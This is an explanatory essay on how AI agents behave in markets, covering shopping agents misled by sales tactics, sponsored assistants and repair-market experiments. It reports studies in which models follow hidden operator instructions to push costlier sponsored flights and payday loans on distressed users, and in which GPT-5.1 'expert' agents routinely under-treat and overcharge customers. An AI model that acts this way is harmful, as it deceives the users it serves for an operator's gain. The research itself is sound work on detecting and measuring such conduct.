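Everyone saw the full total before paying. A buyer who found that a $100 ticket cost $115 with the fee could have gone back and picked one listed at $87, for a total of about $100. Many people did go back to look at other tickets, some several times, but comparing tickets was harder when the listed prices left out the fee. Showing the fee late also affected experienced users, though less strongly.

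Revealing a fee late doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy tickets, but more dropped out when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. One possible reason is that the cinema's customers had already chosen a film, whereas StubHub's customers were choosing among seats at many different prices.

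### How shopping agents handle steering

A shopping agent can add up fees and compare full prices without getting bored. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this when a marketplace favours certain products. They built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with about 70 products and one best choice. Every task had two versions with the same products and prices, one in a neutral marketplace and one in a marketplace that used eight common sales tactics, including sponsored placement, drip pricing and false urgency.

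Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the other. The strongest model in this comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the 20 general shopping tasks, Li and colleagues also tested the tactics one at a time with this model:

| Tactics in use | Best product bought |
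|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favours the platform's preferred products | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

Drip pricing worked better on a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The search results showed the price of a basic version of each product, and the price of the version the user wanted appeared only on the product's own page. Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, each time choosing the one with the misleading price.

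Prominence also affected what the agents bought, beyond bringing products to their attention. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, the number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 to 60 out of 60, and the number that bought it rose from none to 48.

More reasoning helped in the ordinary shopping tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol on its high setting bought the best product 90% of the time despite all eight tactics. But in larger marketplaces, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, it bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version and in none of 50 attempts with the tactics. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. A user who received such a product would have little reason to suspect that there was a better one.

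Li and colleagues then made the agent write down the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the large marketplaces from zero to 80%. However, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored only 4.2% on the ordinary shopping tasks with the same procedure.

These scores don't measure how much money users would lose, since any product other than the best counts as a failure, even a close second. The marketplaces also never promoted the best product, which real ones sometimes would. Newer models may do better. On the low setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.7%, while the previous generation, GPT-5.5, scored only 11.7%.

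### Assistants with sponsors

Sometimes the platform also controls the assistant that gives the advice. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a model works for a flight-booking site. The site instructs the model to favour three sponsoring airlines, and the user doesn't see these instructions. A user wants to fly to Mumbai and can choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one for $500 to $700.

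Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. Two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so 53.0% of the time. Maier and colleagues then tried adding a short request to the user's message:

| Request | Sponsored flight recommended by ten downloadable models | By two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
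| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but it isn't clear how much the table contributed, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without one. Either request could backfire if the listed prices left out a fee or if the user cared about something other than price.

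GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations depended more on the user's wealth than on the site's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed them, but the model recommended the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time to users with $500 and 88% to 93% of the time to users with $200,000. An agent that reveals its principal's wealth may therefore get recommendations for more expensive options.

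Maier and colleagues also asked the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest, to users who described financial distress. The downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts come from a keyword search and include a few negative mentions. They did not test the short requests in this experiment, but they argue that comparison tools would not help because someone in distress cannot shop around. They conclude that the only remaining protection is to train models to refuse such promotions.

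### Charges that buyers can't check

Comparing prices would not tell the café whether its espresso machine needed a new pump. The repair is a credence good, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways to cheat the buyer of one:

- Under-treatment: the machine needs a pump, but the firm only replaces the seal.
- Over-treatment: the machine needs a seal, but the firm fits a pump.
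- Overcharging: the machine needs a seal and gets one, but the firm bills for a pump.

The café will probably notice under-treatment because the machine still doesn't work, but hidden fees and unneeded services leave it with a working machine and a plausible bill.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the common advice that car owners ask the mechanic for the old part. If the repair firm hands over the old pump, it can't have billed for a replacement it never made. But this may only change how the firm cheats. A firm that can overcharge has no reason to over-treat, since it can charge for a pump without paying to fit one. Once the café asks for the old part, a dishonest firm has to fit the unneeded pump to bill for it, and will do so if it makes more profit on pumps than on seals. To catch that, the café would have to recognise that the old pump was still good.

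Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review two rules that could make sellers honest. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service it received, so the seller can't bill for a different one. Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem. In theory, either rule works if sellers compete and the buyer accepts whatever repair the seller recommends. With liability, competition leads sellers to charge one price for any repair, so they gain nothing by exaggerating the fault. With verifiability, it leads them to set prices that earn the same profit on every repair, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one.

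Real markets often fall short of this. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment.

### A repair market of AI agents

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub tested these rules on AI agents. Each simulated market had four experts and four customers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round, each customer had either a small or a big problem, with equal probability. Only the experts knew which it was.

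A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both small and large ones. Before customers chose, each expert posted a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The customer gained 10 points if the expert solved the problem and nothing otherwise, but paid either way. Customers who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

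With no rules, a selfish expert does best by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher of its two prices. Suppose that price is 3. A customer with a small problem ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, and one with a big problem loses 3. On average the customer gets

½ × 7 + ½ × (−3) = 2.

At a price of 3, customers average 2, which is more than the 1.6 they would get by staying out, so they keep coming even if they know that the expert never treats big problems properly. Each customer costs the expert 2, leaving a profit of 1. At a price of 4, customers would average only 1 and do better to stay out.

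An honest expert could charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, earning 1 on each, and its customers would pay 5 on average. Without any rules, a selfish expert could post the same prices but give everyone the cheap treatment and charge 7 for it.

When the market ran for one round without rules, the experts set their prices too high and almost no customers came, except to experts instructed to maximise the combined earnings of both sides. Erlei and Meub then ran markets for 16 rounds. In half of them, each expert kept the same label throughout, so customers could remember how each had treated them. In the other half, the labels changed every round.

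Prices fell and most customers entered the market, but fraud continued. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, which tested people in almost the same set-up. "Default" experts had no stated goal, and "selfish" ones were told to maximise their own earnings.

| Market | Big problems under-treated by people | By default GPT-5.1 | By selfish GPT-5.1 |
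|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, experts anonymous | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| No rules, experts recognisable | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Verifiability, experts anonymous | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Verifiability, experts recognisable | 36% | 99% | 100% |

Customers could easily detect under-treatment. The expensive treatment always worked, so a customer whose problem remained unsolved knew the expert had given the wrong treatment. Customers still came back if the price was low enough. This favoured experts that under-treated, because an expert that treated big problems properly spent 6 on each and could not profitably match a price of 4. Switching experts would seldom have helped, since nearly all of them cheated, but staying out of the market sometimes would have. When customers could recognise selfish experts, they paid an average of 4.1, and at that price a treatment that solves only small problems is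 worth about 0.9 per visit.

Verifiability failed for a related reason. In those markets, default experts that attracted customers charged about 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 to 5.5 for the expensive one, which cost them 6 to provide. Customers could have predicted from these prices and costs that the experts would avoid the expensive treatment, but the GPT-5.1 customers apparently noticed only that the prices were low.

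The effect on customers' earnings is harder to judge, because most of the difference seems to come from which problems customers happened to have. The four customers earned a combined 160 over 16 rounds when the selfish experts were anonymous and 55 when they were recognisable. They would have earned about 102 by staying out of the market. The experts gave almost everyone the cheap treatment in both cases, so a visit succeeded only if the problem happened to be small. The reported prices and earnings imply that about 70% of visits succeeded when experts were anonymous and about half when they were recognisable.

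When Erlei and Meub tested liability, every customer took part and had its problem solved, but default and selfish experts charged about 8 for either treatment. That left customers with 2 on average, the same as in the example where the expert always under-treats and charges 3, and the experts kept the rest of the gain. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in single-round markets, and repeated competition might have lowered the price.

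The experts' instructions made the biggest difference. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, the experts under-treated less than 5% of big problems under every set of rules, though they over-treated at least a quarter of small ones. A customer in a real market could not see such an instruction, and the expert's operator could change it at any time.

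### When someone else is paying

People who buy on someone else's behalf also attract fraud. For *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) sent four research assistants on 256 taxi rides in Athens. The assistants told each driver that they were not from the city and asked for a receipt. In half of the rides, they added that they needed it to get reimbursed by their employer.

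Drivers overcharged in 35.2% of rides when the passenger said an employer was paying and in 22.7% of rides otherwise. Most of the overcharging came from bogus surcharges, such as for airport trips. Detours were no more common after the remark, perhaps because a passenger who doesn't mind the cost may still mind the delay. The remark's effect on the average bill is less certain. When drivers overcharged, they added an average of €3.53 if an employer was paying and €4.81 otherwise, or about €1.24 and €1.09 when averaged over all rides.

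Balafoutas and colleagues think that drivers expected these passengers to check the fare less carefully, although some drivers may simply have felt less guilty about cheating a company. A seller might make the same assumption about an AI agent that spends its principal's money. But software can check more carefully than a passenger would. The researchers detected the overcharging by recording each route with a satellite tracker and calculating the correct fare from the official rates. A buyer's agent with the same data could do this on every ride, but it has no such formula for deciding whether an espresso machine needed a new pump.

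### Honest mistakes and bad luck

In the market run by Erlei and Meub, experts always diagnosed the problem correctly and the right treatment always worked. With real repairs, an honest firm may misdiagnose the fault, or the right repair may fail, so a dishonest firm could use either as an excuse.

*Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zíka, 2021) reports an online experiment on unreliable diagnoses and unreliable services, with 297 experts and 324 buyers. Each buyer needed either a basic or an expensive service but didn't know which. Experts had a test to find out, and they earned more if the buyer chose the expensive service. In one version the test was right only 75% of the time, and in another the services worked only 67% of the time. Some buyers could rate their expert, and the next buyer saw the rating.

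The table shows how many experts chose to recommend the expensive service even when the test indicated that the buyer needed only the basic one:

| | Test and service both reliable | Test right 75% of the time | Service works 67% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 19.6% | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Ratings | 6.0% | 7.8% | 8.0% |

Schniter and colleagues expected experts to cheat more when they had an excuse, but found no significant increase. Ratings reduced cheating overall, though the groups were too small to show this reliably for each version.

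Uncertainty affected whom buyers blamed. When the test and service were reliable, buyers who received an unneeded service were 71 percentage points more likely to give a bad rating than buyers who received honest advice. When the test could be wrong, the difference fell to about 25 points and was no longer statistically significant. Many of these buyers even gave the expert a good rating.

This leniency was reasonable, because an honest expert with a 75% accurate test will recommend the expensive service to a quarter of the buyers who don't need it. If 7.8% of experts are dishonest and always recommend it, only about 25% of the buyers who receive it unnecessarily got it from a dishonest expert.

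Buyers were less reasonable about bad luck. When a service failed by chance, they became 27 percentage points more likely to give a bad rating, although the instructions had told them that services sometimes fail. They did this only when the expert's service failed, not when the basic service did. Later buyers were about 60 percentage points more likely to consult an expert with a good rating than one with a bad rating. As a result, some honest experts lost customers after a random failure, while some dishonest ones kept theirs because buyers assumed the test had been wrong.

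## Who is to blame when many agents each cause a little harm?

Buyers in the experiment by Schniter and colleagues knew which expert had served them, even if they misjudged whether to blame it. When many agents each cause a little harm, a victim may not notice a loss, or may find that no single agent caused it.

### Many victims or many causes

Some harm is small for each victim because it is spread over many people. In 2010 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sued 16 sham companies for putting unauthorised charges of 20 cents to $10 on people's credit cards. Most cardholders didn't notice the charges or didn't bother to dispute them. Those who rang the number on the bill found it disconnected or left a message that nobody returned. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Stealing Millions 25 Cents at a Time*, the scammers made more than 1.35 million charges over four years and took $9.5 million.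 Cardholders disputed 78,724 of the charges, or about 6%.

The average charge was $7. If a dispute takes 20 minutes and the cardholder values an hour at $30, disputing the charge costs $10 in time, so ignoring it was often sensible. But the scheme stands out once someone adds up the charges, which all came from one source. The FTC could name the companies, though not the people behind them.

Other harm has many causes that each contribute a little. Suppose the café's roaster supplies 400 cafés and needs 300 of them to cover its costs. It raises its price by 1%, and the purchasing agents of 150 cafés, all running on the same model, switch to a rival in the same week. The roaster closes. If any one of the 150 had stayed, the roaster would still have had too few customers, at 251. If only one had left, it would have had enough, at 399. So no single café's departure was necessary or sufficient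 for the closure. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no agent is responsible in this counterfactual sense.

Adding up the losses doesn't help here, because the roaster already knows exactly what it lost and who left.

### When only the joint result is visible

Blame is also hard to place when agents work as a team. Suppose five agents handle the café's order. They find a supplier, negotiate, check the quality, arrange delivery and pay. If the beans arrive stale, the café can't tell which agent cut corners. It could tie every agent's pay to the result, so that they all lose money when it is poor.

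Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this can't fully work if the team shares out exactly what it produces. No sharing rule of that kind gives every member a reason to put in the best amount of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. At the best level of effort, the last dollar's worth of effort adds one dollar to the result. If it added more, the team should work harder, and if it added less, the team should work less.
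2. An agent that skips this last bit of effort therefore saves $1 and lowers the result by about $1. To deter it, its pay has to fall by at least $1.
3. Nobody knows which agent skipped the effort, so the pay of all five has to fall by at least $1 each, or $5 in total.
4. The team has only $1 less to share out, so total pay can fall by only $1.

With equal shares, the agent that cuts the corner saves $1 and loses 20 cents. In a team of 50, it would lose two cents.

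The solution is to stop dividing the full output among the agents. Suppose the five agents produce $100 together if each puts in $10 of effort. An outside owner pays each agent $15 if they produce the full $100 and nothing otherwise. An agent that slacks saves at most $10 but loses $15, so all five do their jobs, and the owner keeps the remaining $25. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

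But the owner earns more when the team narrowly fails, because it then keeps nearly $100, so it might even pay one agent to slack. If bad luck can also spoil the result, all five agents sometimes lose their pay even though none of them slacked, like the innocent firms in Green and Porter's price wars.

AI agents respond to these incentives, though not all in the same way. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave an agent a choice between earning 0.35 points for its own work and paying a fee to find a hidden danger in another agent's task. Finding the danger earned the team 1 point in total. With a fee of 0.10 points, the agent gave up 0.45 points to help, so it gained by helping only if its share of the team's point was above 45%. Malenfant varied the fee and the share, and the other agent followed a script.

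OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when helping would have left it 0.05 points better off, and never when it would have left it 0.05 points worse off. Nemotron-3 Ultra followed this pattern almost as strictly. But Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both models understood the payoffs perfectly.

Fable's generosity didn't carry over to a version where no agent followed a script. There it checked for the danger 56% of the time when checking was free and 6% when the fee was 0.15, and its team never succeeded. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that did its share in one team will do so in another. An agent that stops checking also doesn't lie or add charges, so its own record may contain nothing objectionable.

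### Bids that look competitive one at a time

Agents can also jointly cause a loss without working together or knowing about each other. Suppose the roaster sells a surplus sack of beans each week to whichever of two cafés submits the higher sealed bid. Each café's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300.

If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below a fraction *x* of the maximum is *x*². The expected higher bid, as a fraction of the maximum, is then

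∫₀¹ (1 − *x*²) d*x* = 2/3,

so the roaster expects $200. If the two bids always move together, the second bid adds nothing. The roaster expects the average of a single bid, which is 1/2 of the maximum, or $150.

Four auctions are enough to show why this is hard to see:

| | Auction 1 | Auction 2 | Auction 3 | Auction 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café A bids | $60 | $120 | $180 | $240 | $150 |
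| Café B bids, unrelated to A | $180 | $60 | $240 | $120 | $150 |
| Roaster receives | $180 | $120 | $240 | $240 | $195 |
| Café B bids, moving with A | $60 | $120 | $180 | $240 | $150 |
| Roaster receives | $60 | $120 | $180 | $240 | $150 |

Café B bids the same four amounts in both cases, so its average and highest bids are the same whether or not it moves with A. The only difference is how its bids match up with A's.

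*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each colluding agent's own bids follow the same pattern as an honest agent's, any test that uses only one agent's record will flag both equally often. A test that falsely accuses honest agents 5% of the time will also catch colluding agents only 5% of the time, however many bids it uses. Choosing partners based on such a test can't deter collusion either, because honest agents would lose business just as often.

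Both cafés will bid more when bean prices rise, which is innocent, so a test on pairs first subtracts from each bid whatever public information explains. It then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two bids rise and fall together. In simulations with up to 20,000 auctions, tests on pairs reached 100% power, while tests on single agents never did better than chance.

The proof assumes that whatever moves the bids together is independent from one auction to the next. If it carries over between auctions, each agent's own bids will drift, and a test on a single agent's record can detect this. Ordinary price-fixing is also visible in single records. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pricing algorithms raised prices by about 22%, or by 7% to 10% when the algorithms differed.

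### How alike are AI agents?

Two cafés' bids can move together without any agreement if the cafés bought agents that run on the same model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers, each under three sets of instructions, in 200 simulated auctions. After removing the variation that the details of each order could explain, they found an average correlation of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents running on the same model, and a correlation of 0.0001 between agents running on different models.

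A correlation of 0.053 is small. If bids follow a bell curve, it costs the seller about 3% of the gain from having a second bidder. An investigator would need about 2,200 auctions to detect it in a single pair with a 5% false accusation rate and 80% power. Xu and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over 60 pairs. Most of their models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the correlation varied between developers from −0.05 to 0.17.

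The correlation also depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0.3 the correlation was 0.053, but at 1.0 it was indistinguishable from zero. A regulator could in principle require more randomness, but this would make bids more erratic.

Similar agents can do much more damage when they also read the same false information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset whose true value they controlled. When AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in markets where traders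 bought and sold at random.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies a similar risk for ordinary savers, whose financial agents may run on the same few models and all sell at once. A saver who loses money this way might blame a planted rumour if there was one. But if the agents all made the same honest mistake, each one only gave its client bad advice.

### When honest bidders look guilty

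Testing pairs of bidders works in simulations because the honest bidders there act independently, which real honest bidders often don't. Xu and colleagues studied auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain. Their data cover 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days.

Many builders behaved so similarly that a test on pairs would need a very high correlation threshold to avoid accusing honest ones. One lawful reason for the similarity is that an operator may bid under several names. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could link to a single operator, a test that wrongly flags 5% of pairs still needed a threshold of 0.81. They then removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which they assumed shared equipment, and the threshold fell to 0.50. That is more than nine times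 the correlation between AI agents running on the same model.

Longer records barely lower this floor. In 55 pairs with many auctions in common, lengthening the record from 100 auctions to 3,000 cut the correlation that chance alone could produce from 0.15 to 0.03. The floor, before any pairs were removed, fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Similarly, more bills didn't help the café with the wrong benchmark.

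A group of bidders could therefore take money from sellers without standing out. Xu and colleagues estimate that at a correlation of 0.50, two coordinating bidders would cost sellers about 0.5% of revenue, and five would cost them 4.6%.

These figures show how alike bidders can be in one real market, but not how alike AI agents are, because builders don't run on language models. Xu and colleagues could not link the remaining pairs to a common operator, but nobody has established that those pairs are honest. If some of them are colluding, the true floor is lower.

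Still, the five most suspicious pairs of bidders in the data turned out to be innocent. The bidders in these pairs had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but each pair was a single operator lawfully bidding under two names.

### Cause without fault

If the roaster that lost 150 customers sued the cafés, a court would normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. By that test, none of the cafés would be liable.

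English law has a way around this problem. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that advises on how the law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that courts could apply a principle called material contribution when several parties each breached a duty of care and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

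Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed only by people and the other using AI. Both negligently discharge waste into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. If there were a third such plant, and each released 60 units against a threshold of 100, any two would be enough to cross it. Each operator could then correctly argue that the river would have been polluted without its plant's waste, but this is no defence under the principle of material contribution.

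The UK Supreme Court accepted a similar idea about insurance in 2021. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others*, it held that an insured event, in this instance a case of COVID-19, could count as a cause of losses from business interruption even though it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself to cause them.

So a claim can sometimes succeed without a single decisive cause. Fault is harder to establish. The waste plants were negligent, but a café may buy its beans wherever it likes. A bidder likewise owes the seller no duty to differ from a rival it has never heard of. The agents themselves can't be liable because they are not legal persons. The taskforce concluded that, for the same reason, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, in the way an employer is for an employee. A person can still be liable for their own negligence in using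 an AI.

Other branches of law run into the same difficulty:

- **Contract.** The operators of several agents can agree on who pays for what, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that collective behaviour can harm people no such contract covers. It adds that the taskforce left open how contracts and negligence fit together when several AI agents are involved.
- **Product liability.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an EU directive, due to become national law by December 2026, that makes producers of software liable for defects without proof of negligence. An agent that works as designed has no obvious defect, however, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.
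- **Competition law.** Rules against price-fixing generally look for an agreement, and two firms that happened to buy the same model never made one.

Only the supplier of the shared model made choices that affected all 150 cafés, but it may have sold each café the best agent available. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that many decision-makers can end up worse off overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has. A supplier could therefore do harm by selling a better product to more people, and it is hard to call that negligent.

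If agents also learn from each other, even their operators' choices may explain little of the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform, and warns that its conduct "may be untraceable to any single human principal's choices". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, likewise describes failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

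### Counting decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop trying to tell conspirators from lawful lookalikes in such data and count how many independent decision-makers a market contains. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the bidders' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same figure. On one day of Ethereum auctions, Xu and colleagues measured how often each bidder had the leading bid:

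| How bidders are counted | Number counted | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bidding name | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| Names with the same known operator merged | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| Names that bid alike merged as well | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated, so whether this market is highly concentrated depends on the counting rule. A seller can also act on the count without accusing anyone. If the roaster learns that its two bidders act as one, it can invite a third, independent bidder and raise its expected price from $150 back to $200.

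Counting also introduces errors. Xu and colleagues could identify the operators of only half the builders. When they merged names by behaviour alone, one setting split a single operator's five names into separate groups and combined two operators that were listed as separate.

With AI agents, it isn't even clear what to count. Two cafés with different owners may use the same model, and two different models may still think alike. In the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues, seven models that responded to the same 64 scenarios were more alike the more capable they were, and having the same developer made no significant difference. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters were wrong about the same questions. Correlated agents, like the café's correlated bills, are worth fewer independent ones. For ten agents, the three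 studies give very different answers:

| Task | Correlation between agents | What ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding, same model (Xu and colleagues) | 0.053 | 6.8 |
| Bidding, different models (Xu and colleagues) | 0.0001 | 10.0 |
| Trading, different models (Ross and colleagues) | about 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Forecasting, same model (*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*) | 0.679 | 1.4 |
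| Forecasting, different models (same study) | 0.396 | 2.2 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts have a right answer that all competent models approach, while bids don't. If so, a regulator would have to measure independence separately for each kind of decision. Counting suppliers would give a roughly correct measure for the bidding agents but greatly overstate independence among the forecasters, where replacing one model with several adds the equivalent of less than one independent forecaster.

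Rewarding variety may not make agents more varied. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also cites experiments in which AI agents stayed alike even when the payoffs favored being different, whereas people in the same position diverged. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes agents that act alike by default from those that do so for strategic reasons. Changing the payoffs might lead the strategic agents to act differently, but agents that are alike by default may need different models or more randomness.

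Counting bidders that act alike as one also doesn't compensate anyone for past harm. Five cafés that secretly agreed to bid alike would count as one bidder, and so would five that happened to buy the same software. Unless the rules impose a charge without proof of blame, the five conspirators would keep what they had already taken from the roaster.

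## What can complaints from victims show?

One café's complaint that its roaster overcharged it proves little, because the café may have had bad luck or misjudged the fair price. Fifty complaints about the same roaster could reveal a pattern, but a roaster with many customers will get complaints even if it is honest. Interpreting the fifty requires knowing how many complaints a typical seller of that size gets.

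Dai and colleagues compare a group's share of all reports with its share of the system's users. A report is a complaint from someone who believes the system harmed them. Most of their groups are demographic, such as young men, but they mention that a group could also be everyone who received one batch of a medicine. By the same logic, it could be everyone who bought from one sales agent.

### From complaints to risk

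Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 dealings a month, and the roaster's agent makes 400 of them (4%). Customers submit 200 reports, and 14 of these (7%) concern the roaster. The roaster's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of dealings.

That doesn't mean the roaster harms customers 1.75 times as often as the average seller, because its customers may just complain more readily. Dai and colleagues allow for this with the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. Suppose this ratio is at most *b* times the average among the roaster's customers, and the roaster's true share of reports is at least β times its share of dealings. Its relative risk, meaning how often its customers suffer harm compared with the average customer, then satisfies

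relative risk ≥ β/*b*.

Dai and colleagues give an example in which no group over-reports by more than 25%, so *b* is 1.25. If a test finds a 1.75-fold excess of reports, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which would mean the roaster's customers suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

Fourteen reports in one month are not enough to establish that excess. A seller with 4% of the dealings and an average rate of complaints can expect eight reports a month, but it will get 14 or more in about 3% of months. If the marketplace has 25 such sellers, there is a better than even chance that at least one reaches 14 by luck in a given month.

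Dai and colleagues therefore test the reports as they arrive and divide the permitted false accusation rate by the number of groups. With 25 sellers to watch, the bettor in the test described earlier has to turn $1 into $500 instead of $20. Because winnings multiply, reaching $500 takes only about twice as many reports as reaching $20.

Suppose the roaster's true share of reports is 12%, and the marketplace wants to show that it is above 7%. The best bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.71 for each report about the roaster and by 0.95 for each report about anyone else. The money reaches $500 after about 390 reports, about 47 of which concern the roaster. Collecting that many reports takes two months. If the true share is only 8%, the marketplace needs about 8,400 reports, which would take three and a half years.

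Small sellers are also harder to catch. If the marketplace has 1,000 sellers of equal size and one attracts three times its share of reports, the same test needs about 27,000 reports in total, including about 80 against that seller. A seller that takes a new name after every 40 reports would usually escape detection.

### What carries over to sellers

The method requires knowing each group's share of users. A marketplace knows how many transactions each seller makes, but perhaps nobody knows this for agents that trade all over the web.

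Its basic form also assumes that reports arrive independently. A news story about one seller could prompt complaints from many customers who would otherwise have stayed silent. If many customers' agents run on the same model and misread the same invoice format, they may all report the same honest seller.

The limit on over-reporting is harder to justify for sellers than for medicines. A seller can target customers who rarely check their bills, whereas a vaccine maker doesn't pick people who are unlikely to complain to receive a bad batch. If a seller exploits customers twice as often as average, but its victims are only half as likely to complain, its share of reports will match its share of dealings. A flag can therefore show that a seller is worse than average, but sellers without a flag may be worse than average too.

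Being worse than average is also a relative standard, so the method can't flag a hidden fee that every seller charges.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues used VAERS, the US database of possible vaccine side effects, to try the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided patients into 29 groups by age and sex and set the overall false accusation rate at 10%. When they tested for a twofold excess, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The younger group took longer to flag partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

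These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis. Myocarditis is also much easier to recognise than an overcharge because doctors diagnose it. VAERS combines patients' voluntary reports with mandatory ones from health professionals and manufacturers.

Mortgages were a harder test. Dai and colleagues used 2019 records from three of the largest US lenders, covering 183,000 applicants in 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as harmed if a lender rejected them despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. No one had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated three patterns of complaining. The table shows how many reports the betting method needed, on average over 100 runs, before it flagged any group:

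| Excess tested for | Applicants with healthier finances complain more | Everyone rejected complains | Applicants with worse finances complain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4-fold | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6-fold | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8-fold | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The groups it flagged first had suffered more harm, with average relative risks between 1.65 and 1.98. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. When applicants with worse finances complained more, it found a 1.6-fold excess after only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. In that simulation, one group made 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as the average, far above the limit of 1.25 that a marketplace might have assumed.

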